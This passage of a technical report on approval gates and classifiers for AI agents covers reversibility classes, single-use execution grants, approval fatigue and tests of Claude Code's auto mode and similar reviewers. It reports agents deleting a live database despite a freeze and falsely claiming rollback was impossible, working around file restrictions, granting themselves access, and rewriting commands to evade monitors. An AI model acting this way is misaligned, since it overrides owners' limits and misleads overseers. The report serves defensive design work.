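To see how the classes would work in practice, Waghmare and Sufi applied them to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The runs came from AgentDojo and τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service jobs. Attacks succeeded in 47 runs, and the action responsible was identifiable in 29 of them.

Their software includes a session guard. Once an agent has read data, the guard treats any call that could send data out as R4, unless every destination is on an approved list. The guard would have held the harmful action in all 29 runs. A simpler rule that held writes and allowed reads would have held it in 18. In 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have triggered 1,904 approval requests and the simpler rule 1,895.

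All 11 extra cases came from Slack tasks, and they depend on how the rules treat web page visits. The guard treats a visit as a possible leak because the requested address can carry private data to whoever runs the site. When Waghmare and Sufi counted visits as ordinary reads, coverage fell to 18 of 29, the same as under the simpler rule. The five classes otherwise caught no more of these attacks than a division into reads and writes, so an operator could get the same gain by adding a check on web addresses to the simpler rule.

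The replay counts the points at which the software would have paused. Nobody reran the agents with the guard in place, and a real pause could have changed what the agent did next.

### Refusing calls that have no undo

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, go further and refuse a call if their software can't find an adequate way to undo it. A person writes down in advance how each tool's effects can be reversed. An exact inverse scores *w*, the writer's confidence in it from 0 to 1. A compensating step that loses a fraction *l* of the original value scores

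*w* × (1 − *l*),

and an irreversible action scores 0. A sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and the software refuses anything below 0.80. Even with full confidence, a cancellation that loses a quarter of the value scores 0.75, so the agent may not make the booking in the first place.

Kang and colleagues tested this on six models in three kinds of customer service. Average task scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and service. Four of the six models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on airline tasks, but the two models that had done best on retail tasks without the gate lost 0.21 and 0.24 points on those tasks. One plausible reason is that retail customers often ask for something the agent can't undo, and refusing the action fails the task. The scores measure completed work, not prevented harm, so POLAR might still have stopped harmful mistakes. If such calls were held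 for approval instead of refused, a person could allow the legitimate ones.

### Classes for finance and for coding agents

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose 12 classes for banks and similar firms.

| Class | Example | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| A1, read | Look up a transaction | Not applicable |
| A2, analyse | Score or reconcile figures | Not applicable |
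| A3, draft | Write an email for a person to send | Full |
| A4, recommend | Suggest how to resolve a case | Full |
| A5, write internally | Add a case note | Reversible |
| A6, commit internally | Close a case | Partial |
| A7, communicate externally | Notify a customer | Hard to reverse |
| A8, make a bounded transaction | Block a card | Partial |
| A9, move funds | Release a wire transfer | Irreversible |
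| A10, file with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | Irreversible, with legal effect |
| A11, change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions | Irreversible, and adds risk |
| A12, delegate | Create a sub-agent | Adds to what the agent can do |

The invoice agent's three tools fall into A1, A7 and A9. The classes are ordered mostly by reversibility, but the last two rank highest because they can expand what an agent is able to do next. A company can revoke a permission in seconds but may be unable to undo what an agent did with it.

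OATS, a system that checks coding agents' commands, ranks its 33 action classes by severity instead. According to Taneja and Weber's *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), an agent with a good record can earn the right to take actions in 20 of the classes without approval. The other 13 always need approval, and they include running code from the internet, deleting repositories and reading stored credentials. Reading a password changes nothing, so a scheme that ranked actions only by what they change would put it among the safest. Hsu and colleagues address this by recording how sensitive an agent's data is separately from its action classes.

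In a live test, Claude Sonnet 5 followed the installation instructions for 53 software add-ons. For 23 of them, it attempted at least one action from the 13 restricted classes, and OATS stopped it every time. But OATS sorts each command by its text alone, without considering earlier commands. Taneja and Weber rewrote dangerous commands in eight ways that kept their effect, and OATS recognised an average of 52% across the eight. It missed all three commands that downloaded a script, made it executable and then ran it as separate steps, because no single step looks like running code from the internet.

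### How often agents do something irreversible

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of the tool calls on its public API appeared irreversible, based on Claude's classification of a random sample of 998,481 calls. A gate that held only those calls would produce 8 prompts per 1,000 calls.

The rate in a particular job can be far from that average. Suppose the invoice agent reads 12 invoices and five supplier files, makes 12 payments and emails 12 payment notices. If the gate holds every payment and email, it holds 24 of the 41 calls, or 585 per 1,000. Waghmare and Sufi's session guard would have held about 217 per 1,000 calls in the harmless runs, partly because it also holds R2 and R3 actions and partly because those runs were mostly customer service. The rate also depends on which actions count as irreversible. Anthropic gives emailing a customer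 as an example of an irreversible action, but Zhai and colleagues would call it compensable.

The estimate covers late 2025 and early 2026, and the rate has probably changed since. Anthropic expects agents to spread into areas with higher stakes, such as finance and customer service, which would tend to raise the rate. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, and growth in coding would tend to lower the rate, because a coding agent may edit and test files many times before it does anything permanent. A later Anthropic report found that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. Without a newer measurement, it isn't clear which effect is larger.

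### The Replit deletion

An agent can also be wrong about whether its action is reversible. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from the software company Replit when it deleted a live database, despite a freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the database contained records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work.

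In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the rollback worked, even though the agent had claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory guide already stated that rollbacks included database changes. A Replit spokesperson told IT Brew (*How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, 2026) that the agent had "hallucinated" the answer, and that the company had since made the agent search the documentation.

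The rollback in Replit's guide also discards every change made after the chosen checkpoint, so a user who believed the agent and kept working would have lost more by restoring the data later. Restoring a database also requires permission, which Replit now gives only to people who can already edit that database.

Treating a permanent action as reversible would be more dangerous than the opposite mistake. If an agent wrongly reported that a backup existed, an enforcement point that relied on the report could classify a permanent deletion as restorable and let it run. An action's class should therefore depend on a recovery method that someone has tested, not on the agent's report.

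## Escalation gates: how an action is held and released

An escalation gate has to hold a risky call and then make sure the call that runs is the one the reviewer approved. Suppose the company in the invoice job holds every payment above 3,000 dollars. Ten of the 12 payments run without review, and a finance manager has to approve the other two, for 4,000 and 3,400 dollars.

### The life cycle of a held call

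*Containing the Autonomous Operator*, the October 2026 security design for agents that manage servers, describes how a gate handles one call. An alert reports errors in a checkout service, and the agent proposes a restart. Restarts in production need approval, so the gateway, the design's main enforcement point, suspends the call. An on-call engineer sees who made the request, the reason, the exact arguments and a preview of the change. If the engineer approves, the gateway forwards the call to Kubernetes, the system that runs software across the servers. Kubernetes checks the call against its own rules before applying it.

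The gateway ties the approval to a hash of the tool and its arguments. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the input changes, so the agent can't use the approval for a different call. The approval also expires, but the paper doesn't specify that it works only once. Without that limit, an agent could restart the service repeatedly until the approval expires. The paper reports no measurements of how the gate performs.

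While the call waits for approval, the system described in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) saves the tool, the arguments, the records they refer to and the risk assessment. After approval, it runs the saved call rather than asking the model to write it again. The agent can do other work during the wait, so the invoice agent could pay the ten smaller invoices while the manager considers the larger ones. If the reviewer refuses, the agent receives the reason.

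The reviewer's screen should show the call itself, because an agent's summary can leave out important details. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) gives the example of an agent that emails a report to the user's boss and secretly copies in an outsider. The agent's description mentions only the boss. An approval request built from the call lists both recipients and puts the agent's explanation in a box marked as untrusted.

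### Exact, single-use and short-lived

European rules already require much of this for payments made by people. As Kodathala and colleagues explain, the code that authorises a remote payment must be linked to the amount and the payee, the payer must see both, and any change to either invalidates the code. Without such a link, an agent could get approval to pay 1,150 dollars to one supplier and use that approval to pay 4,000 dollars to another.

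Kodathala and colleagues tested how software for building agents handles approvals. In four of the eight mechanisms where they could measure it, a call could still be changed after approval. Three prevented this, and one prevented it unless an attacker could write to the stored session. Five of seven mechanisms ran an approved call twice if someone restored the agent's earlier state, because restoring it erased the record that the approval had been used.

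They also built a gateway, ASU, that ties each approval to the exact call. In scripted tests, a compromised agent that changed the arguments after approval, or reused an old approval, succeeded every time when the approval covered a whole run or session, and never against ASU. The designs nearly guarantee these results, but the tests confirm that the checks work.

A single-use approval, like a budget, needs a rule for failed calls. Under *Agenra* (2026), a system for authorising agents' actions, a call uses up its approval even if the tool fails. The agent then needs a safe way to find out what happened. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product manager Vivek Vuppala recommends that an identical retry return the original tracking number instead of creating a second request.

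Choosing the expiry time is harder. A long-lived approval may outlast the reasons for it, while a short one forces the reviewer to decide again. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that too many repeat requests cause fatigue and encourage people to grant broad, lasting approvals. *Approved Too Late* (2026) observes that most safeguards assess an action at the time of the check and don't estimate how long the result will stay valid. An expiry time is therefore a rough guess, so the enforcement point should also check the relevant facts just before releasing the action.

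### Execution grants

*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the decision to allow an action from the authority to carry it out. A positive decision produces a signed-off record of the call, the rules, the evidence and the surrounding facts. The system can then issue an execution grant, which permits that one call. A grant starts as ISSUED and can end as CONSUMED, EXPIRED or REVOKED.

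When the agent tries to use the grant, the enforcement point allows it only if all of these conditions hold:

- The grant is still ISSUED and the current time is within its validity period.
- The call is identical to the one in the decision record.
- The rules have the same version numbers as before.
- The evidence and surrounding facts are unchanged and still satisfy the rules.

As with a shared budget, the checks, the change to CONSUMED and the action itself must happen as one indivisible step. Otherwise the agent could use the grant twice, or a fact could change between the check and the action. A unique number on each grant can prevent double use only if servers share a record of which numbers have been used. Without that record, two servers could each accept the same number.

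Wu, Zhang and colleagues wrote a small Python version for one kind of financial transfer. Their example permits a payment of 7,500 units of a digital currency to Alice, and changing the recipient to Bob makes the grant unusable. All 34 fixed test cases gave the expected decision and reason, as did all 15 checks on the handling of grants. In each of 100 trials, exactly one of 32 simultaneous requests to use the same grant succeeded. In another 100 trials, a request to use a grant raced against a request to revoke it, and no payment followed a revocation.

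The concurrency results are weaker evidence than the 3,200 attempts suggest. The program keeps its grants in the memory of one machine and uses a lock, and any correct lock would produce a single winner. A company with several servers and an outside bank faces a harder problem. The fixed cases were useful during development because they showed that the program that makes decisions and the one that verifies them gave different reasons for refusing a request with an empty target.

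The condition on surrounding facts can also be too strict. The transfer example includes the account's exact balance among those facts. If the invoice company did the same, each small payment would change the balance and invalidate the approval for the large one. The company should record only facts that should stop the payment if they change, and check separately that the account has enough money.

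### Approving the 4,000-dollar invoice

At 09:20 the agent makes a call to pay the 4,000-dollar invoice, INV-03. The gate holds the call, and the finance manager approves it four minutes later.

```
APPROVAL P1
  Call
    tool           pay_invoice
    invoice        INV-03
    supplier       Supplier C
    amount         4,000 dollars
  Facts behind the decision
    bank account   ending 4471 (supplier file, version 8)
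    invoice        unpaid
    rule           hold payments above 3,000 (version 5)
  Agent            the invoice agent (key A), under warrant W1
  Fingerprint      F1, computed from all the lines above
  Approved         09:24, by the finance manager
  Expires          09:39
  State            ISSUED
```

At 09:27 someone changes Supplier C's bank account to one ending 9020, which creates version 9 of the supplier file. At 09:30 the agent tries to make the payment. The enforcement point rebuilds the record from current data and computes a new fingerprint, F2. F2 doesn't match F1, so the payment fails, even though P1 is unused and has nine minutes left.

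A fingerprint of only the tool and its arguments would have let this payment through. The arguments are still INV-03, Supplier C and 4,000 dollars, because `pay_invoice` looks up the account number in the supplier's file instead of taking it as an argument. The approval therefore has to include the account number that the lookup returned. The enforcement point must also pass that number to the bank, since a second lookup could return a different one.

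The new details may be genuine, or a fraudster may have persuaded someone to change them. The gate can't distinguish the two cases, so it sends the manager a new request showing both account numbers. Paying the old account would follow the original approval exactly, but that account may be closed.

### When an approved call has other effects

*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar case, in which a company blocks a supplier after someone has approved the supplier's invoice. Its system, EffectMatch, rejects the old approval because the state of the task has changed. EffectMatch also checks what an approved call does. If marking an invoice as paid also triggers an unapproved notification, EffectMatch finds the extra change before the database makes it permanent and cancels both changes.

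This goes further than matching the call. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) found that even a command identical to the approved one can have extra effects, because a project's settings may attach further steps to it. In tests on 206 public business tasks, EffectMatch let every correct run finish and stopped every incorrect change the researchers introduced. But it needs a system that can hold changes for inspection, and a company usually can't inspect a bank transfer and then cancel it. For outside services, EffectMatch can only stop later work when the result is wrong or unclear.

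### Gates set by rule and requests from the agent

A rule triggers the gate for INV-03, however the agent assesses the invoice. An agent can also decide to stop and ask for help. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, call the rule-triggered stop a checkpoint and reserve "escalation" for stops the agent initiates. They recommend a checkpoint where people know in advance that a step needs review, and escalation where reliability varies in ways that nobody can specify beforehand.

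Rules fail in cases their writers didn't foresee. A 2,900-dollar invoice with a bank account that changed yesterday would pass the 3,000-dollar rule, though a good agent might notice the change and ask. Agent-initiated escalation fails when the agent doesn't recognise its own mistake, when planted text has persuaded it that the payment is fine, or when it is misaligned and prefers not to be checked. The agent's requests are a useful addition to a rule, but they can't serve as a limit on the agent. Safin and Balta add that vague or frequent requests make people trust the system less.

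One of their examples falls between the two. A public organisation used agents to sort incoming documents and email them to the right department. At first an expert had to approve every email. As the sorting improved, the designers changed this so that an expert reviewed only the documents for which the classifier's confidence fell below a threshold. This saves a lot of reviewing, but a document that the classifier misclassifies with high confidence is emailed without review.

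Scores like this are better treated as risk signals than as mandatory rules. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, distinguish "hard" rules, which always block or escalate a call, from "soft" ones, which contribute to a wider assessment. In their sample policy, a payment above a set amount triggers a hard rule, while trading in volatile shares raises a soft warning. They have not tested the framework in real use.

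A risk signal should be able to add a review but not remove one. If a low score could cancel the 3,000-dollar rule, an attacker could avoid review just by making a false invoice look routine. The sample policy's hard rule on destructive shell commands also includes an assessment by a language model, so anyone who adopts the policy should make sure the model can't cancel a mandatory escalation.

### When no reviewer is available

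A gate needs a rule for when nobody answers, and the safe rule is to refuse the action. If silence counted as approval, an agent could get a payment through by asking at night. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, treats a run as attended only if the harness can confirm that a person typed the message that started it. A scheduled run is unattended, so a call that needs approval may get no answer. Joshi also recommends telling the model whether a person refused or nobody was there, because a model that misunderstands the refusal may try to get around it.

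The company could name a backup approver for INV-03, but it should do so in its rules rather than let the agent choose. A late approval may not be enough. Warrant W1 expires at 10:00, so if the manager approves at 10:05, the agent also needs a new warrant before it can pay.

### One decision for several actions

Approving calls one by one is tedious, and many products let people approve more at once. The survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined runtime approval in 15 production systems and found that most ask about single commands or calls, while others ask once about a whole plan or session.

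Wu, Zhang and colleagues don't allow one grant to cover a set of actions. The manager could still approve both large invoices at once if the screen listed each payment in full and the system then issued a separate grant for each. A change to Supplier C's account would then cancel only the grant for INV-03.

Approving "similar" future calls is riskier. Kodathala and colleagues let a user do this in ASU, but each approval fixes the recipient and limits the amount, number of uses and duration. They then simulated an agent that tried to send something to a different recipient. With a simulated reviewer who usually noticed such changes, the option reduced the attack's success rate from 20% to zero. With a careless reviewer, it raised the rate from 30% to 70%, because one careless approval also covered the later calls. Kodathala and colleagues assumed the reviewers' error rates, so the direction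 of the effect is more informative than its size.

### Requests from a sub-agent

Suppose the payment sub-agent asks to pay INV-03. Its warrant, W2, covers only the ten smaller invoices, so the enforcement point should refuse without contacting the manager. An approval satisfies the gate but doesn't widen the warrant. *Agenra* similarly requires a call to pass two separate checks, a reviewer's approval and the agent's quota.

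If a sub-agent has authority to make a call that needs approval, the record should name both the sub-agent and the agent that delegated the work. Safin and Balta point out that a sub-agent's errors are harder to attribute than a person's. The approval shouldn't pass between agents. In *APPA* (2026), a system that controls where agents may send information, an approval applies to one call in one agent's run, and a new sub-agent inherits none of its parent's pending approvals.

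### What a refused agent does next

Agents can usually still complete a task after the system denies a call. In the simulated customer-service tests in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), agents completed 52 of the 68 airline tasks and 108 of the 131 retail tasks in which at least one call was denied. Many of these calls came too early, because the agent had not yet looked something up or obtained the customer's consent.

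Agents often repeat a refused call if they don't know what was wrong with it. *LEANGUARD* (2026) reports that explaining each denial reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719 across five models. Agents met the missing requirement and then completed the action in 9.1% of cases, up from 5.5%. *APPA* also lists the permitted alternatives in the refusal.

An agent may also look for another way to get the same effect. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) tested coding agents on a file they couldn't edit. When the restriction was unexplained, they worked around it in 87% to 94% of cases, perhaps because it looked like a fault. When the project's instructions included an explicit rule, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never did this, but Kimi K3 still did in 13 of 100 cases. In one of them, it acknowledged the rule and then planned how to get around it.

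Vuppala saw something similar while testing an assistant that could file requests for access to company data. After a tester mentioned that the data's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access directly. Vuppala recommends giving the agent a connection that can check access but not change it, and leaving changes to a separate service that acts only on a recorded approval. So for the invoice job, the 3,000-dollar rule has to cover every tool that can move money, not just `pay_invoice`.

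## Who should answer the gate: people, classifiers or both

The finance manager in the invoice job has only two payments to approve all morning. A programmer supervising a coding agent may face hundreds of requests in one session. Several companies now send most of those requests to a second model, usually called a classifier, which approves or blocks each call before it runs. The choice between a person and a classifier depends on what information each one has and how thoroughly each one still checks requests late in a long session.

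### The case for asking a person

A person often knows things that aren't recorded anywhere. The finance manager may have spoken to Supplier C that morning about its new bank account, and a classifier would have no access to that conversation.

A person can also give consent, while a classifier can only estimate whether the person would. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that in most of the misses it examined, its classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that something the user had said earlier covered the action. In one example, it took a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the history of shared code. Software practitioners surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) likewise cared whether an action matched what they wanted, not only whether the rules allowed it.

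Accountability is another reason to have a person answer the gate. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the business software company Gusto, checks every call himself when an agent works on live infrastructure. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he says in Vorwerck (2026), *Running auto mode in production*.

Holding a person accountable for approvals does much less good if the review is a formality. A manager who approves everything will take the blame for a bad payment without having done anything to prevent it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers leave oversight almost entirely to users and give them few means of doing it well.

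### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when a reviewer faces many requests, nearly all harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the requests are safe, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and the high approval rate doesn't prove that users have stopped reading.

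What people do to avoid the prompts is better evidence. According to the same article, 62% of users have either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files. (Some reports had both problems.)

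Mitchell and colleagues connect this to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are to step in. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer's attention as a limited resource. In its simulation, sending the reviewer more requests improves safety up to a point and then reduces it. The paper used AI personas instead of human reviewers, so nobody yet knows where that point lies for real people.

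A classifier does not tire, and a company can run as many copies as it needs. But it can make the wrong decision if it receives poor information or interprets information badly.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Auto mode is an escalation gate at which a classifier answers most requests in the user's place. Anthropic introduced it in March 2026 as an option and made it the default for individual and team plans in August. By November it was the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. Each tool call goes through these steps, with a few exceptions:

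1. The user's own rules apply first. They can allow a call, refuse it or require a prompt. Auto mode suspends any "allow" rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.
2. Calls that only read data run without review, and so do edits to files inside the project.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and the creation of sub-agents.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a one-word answer and is told to block when in doubt. In Anthropic's March tests, it blocked 8.5% of harmless calls. The second stage examines only the calls the first flags, and reasons about each one before deciding. This reduced wrongful blocks to 0.4% of 10,000 real calls. But the second stage can only release calls, so it also let through some dangerous ones that the first had flagged. On a set of real overeager actions, the miss rate rose from 6.6% after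 the first stage to 17% after both.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its calls. The agent therefore can't persuade the classifier to allow a bad action by explaining it, and text planted in a web page can't reach the classifier directly. A separate filter scans tool results and warns the agent about suspicious content. When Anthropic tried including the explanations and results, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. When Anthropic gave it only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

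With this design, the classifier can't check facts that appear only in a tool's results. In the invoice job, it would receive the principal's request and the call to pay 1,150 dollars, but not the invoice, so it couldn't check whether the amount was right. An exact warrant could catch a wrong amount. Anthropic has since given the classifier some more context, including the project's standing instructions. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier also receives a report on whether there is any.

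When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and the user answers the prompts again. If the user approves the call, auto mode resumes. In March, runs with no user present ended at this point. In the current version, the call doesn't run but the agent keeps working.

Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push", and the classifier will block matching calls. But the classifier rereads these limits from the conversation each time, so compaction can remove them, as it removed Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must be guaranteed. To lift a block, a user has to name the specific action, and the permission normally covers it only once.

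### The study of 1,053 testers

To compare auto mode with human review for its August 2026 article, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and answered permission prompts as they went. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

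The testers blocked 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that 800 were blocked only by the classifier and six only by the tester, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

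If either the person or the classifier could refuse a command, together they would block 943, or 89.6%. That is six more than the classifier would block alone, and blocking those six requires the person to keep answering every prompt.

The testers and the classifier also tended to miss the same commands. The testers blocked six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, but would have blocked about 16 if they had done as well on these as they did overall. These commands were probably harder for people to recognise too, so a second reviewer adds less than you would expect from the separate scores.

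The figure of 943 also depends on who makes the final decision. If the classifier's blocks went to a person who could overrule them, and that person decided as the testers did, only 137 commands would stay blocked. People would probably take a rare warning more seriously than a routine prompt, but the study didn't test this.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different testers rather than following individuals over time.

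The study calls for caution because Anthropic was testing its own product and benefits if customers accept fewer interruptions. The testers may have been careless because their own data wasn't at risk, although they knew someone was evaluating them. The 89% also needs to be read with the rate of wrongful blocks, since a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. The closest figure for that rate is the 0.4% from March, which comes from an earlier version and different calls.

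In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but notes that it still missed 11% of the commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on prompt injection. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that these weaknesses are unlikely to reverse it for routine coding prompts, but it is much weaker evidence about a finance manager who reviews two payments in a morning.

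### What other tests of auto mode found

Anthropic's 17% miss rate from March comes from 52 actions that agents had attempted in employees' sessions, of which the classifier missed about nine. In each case, the employee had refused the action at the time or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample is realistic, but so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

For the August article, Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each one and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

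This comparison uses real work, but users chose their own mode. Anthropic had advised people to keep reviewing high-stakes infrastructure themselves, so the manual sessions may have involved riskier jobs. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged more minor problems in auto mode, the share of serious ones would fall even if auto mode prevented nothing.

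Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode independently in April and got a far worse result. They wrote 128 requests for jobs such as cancelling old computing tasks or deleting stale files. Each request had a clear goal, but many left the exact targets vague, and the right items sat next to similar ones that the agent had no permission to touch. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 unsafe changes the agent attempted (81.0%).

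Of those misses, 51 were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode doesn't send to the classifier. The classifier still missed 64 (70.3%) of the 91 unsafe actions it did review, and it blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. It was better at stopping broad operations than precise actions on a single wrong target. Ji and colleagues suggest that it treats large batches as risky instead of checking whether the user has authority over each item. It could hardly check that without the results of the agent's lookups.

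Anthropic commissioned two further tests. In the first, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. Anthropic improved the classifier in response to some of the attacks, and Apollo then retested it on those attacks and on others Anthropic had never had access to. The miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%.

In the second, Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the classifier contributed little to this result, because the models resisted almost every attack without it. With no permission checks, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average.

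| Sample | Unsafe cases | Missed by auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Real overeager actions, March | 52 | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data, March | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Ambiguous requests, Ji and colleagues, April | 142 | 81.0% |
| Clearly dangerous commands, August | 1,053 | 11% |
| Apollo's attacks after the improvements, August | – | 7% |

These rates can't be compared directly. An obviously dangerous command is easier to catch than one that is wrong only because a file belongs to somebody else. Anthropic also changed the classifier between tests, so the difference between 17% in March and 11% in August doesn't measure an improvement. Ji and colleagues also caution against direct comparisons with their 81.0%, which comes from a deliberate stress test. An operator should look for the sample that most resembles its own work, which is probably Ji and colleagues' sample if that work involves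 vague instructions about shared resources.

### Reviewers at OpenAI and Cursor

OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature, Auto-review, which examines only requests to go beyond the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration based on OpenAI's internal use. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and 720 go to the reviewer, which approves 713 and denies seven. The agent finds a safer route in four of those seven cases and stops to ask the user in three. Under manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

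The reviewer's approval rate here is 99%, compared with 97% for Claude Code's users, but it denied 90.3% of artificial overeager actions in tests. A reviewer can therefore approve almost everything and still catch dangerous actions, and only planted or known dangerous cases can show whether it does.

Unlike Claude Code's classifier, the Codex reviewer receives tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts, according to OpenAI's user guide, *Auto-review*. This should help with questions such as who owns a file, but it also lets planted text reach the reviewer. In the Trajectory Labs test, Auto-review cut the success rate of attacks against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03%, when the model had full access, to 5.83%. OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer soon after the test, so the 5.83% figure may be out of date.

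Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. Newer models may be less likely to keep trying after a denial. In a test described in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the Astra model never tried to get round one. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security and isn't meant to catch a model that hides its intentions, which could make a harmful request look harmless.

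The code editor Cursor reviews agents' actions with a small model that can open files in the project before deciding whether to block an action. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and interrupts about 7% of chats at least once. They don't report how often it allows actions it should block, so these figures show how convenient the reviewer is but not how safe. A classifier doesn't get tired, but it can be inconsistent, so Gomes and McPeak also ran the same cases repeatedly to find ones that the model sometimes allowed and sometimes blocked.

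### Would fewer, richer decisions restore attention?

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual prompts. They evidently read the plans, but they reject them for many reasons, including taste, so the figure doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step.

Better information does seem to help people judge requests. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. Some requests were unsafe only because of an earlier step. For example, the agent asked to send an auditor a file it had built from data the user wanted to keep private. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens.

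| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| User's instructions and full history added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The last two screens contained the same facts, and the difference between them could be chance. Even with the best screen, volunteers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. They also took twice as long as they did with the short description, which is practical only when there are few decisions. At 33 seconds each, the 720 requests in OpenAI's illustration would take more than six and a half hours, while the invoice job's two approvals would take about a minute.

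The study doesn't show whether people would stay attentive for long, because each session had only 12 requests and half of the requests were unsafe. In real use, unsafe requests are rare and a reviewer may wait weeks for one.

Reducing the number of prompts doesn't seem to be enough by itself. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people with no software background to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day, in sessions that averaged about 11 minutes. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. People who were asked about every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. In a second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the person, including all seven that went too far. This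 group blocked 53.9%, so fewer prompts did not lead to better decisions.

A third group set rules in advance for reading private data, spending, sending and deleting. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They received about 11 prompts each, yet approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. The group blocked about 40% of the seven excessive actions. An "ask" rule provides little protection if people approve most of the actions it refers to them.

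Yan's participants had nothing at stake, and some of the excessive actions were mild enough that a user might reasonably welcome them. Eighteen prompts are also too few to produce the fatigue that Anthropic measured after 50. Cutting hundreds of prompts to a handful could therefore still help, but these results are a reason not to assume that it would.

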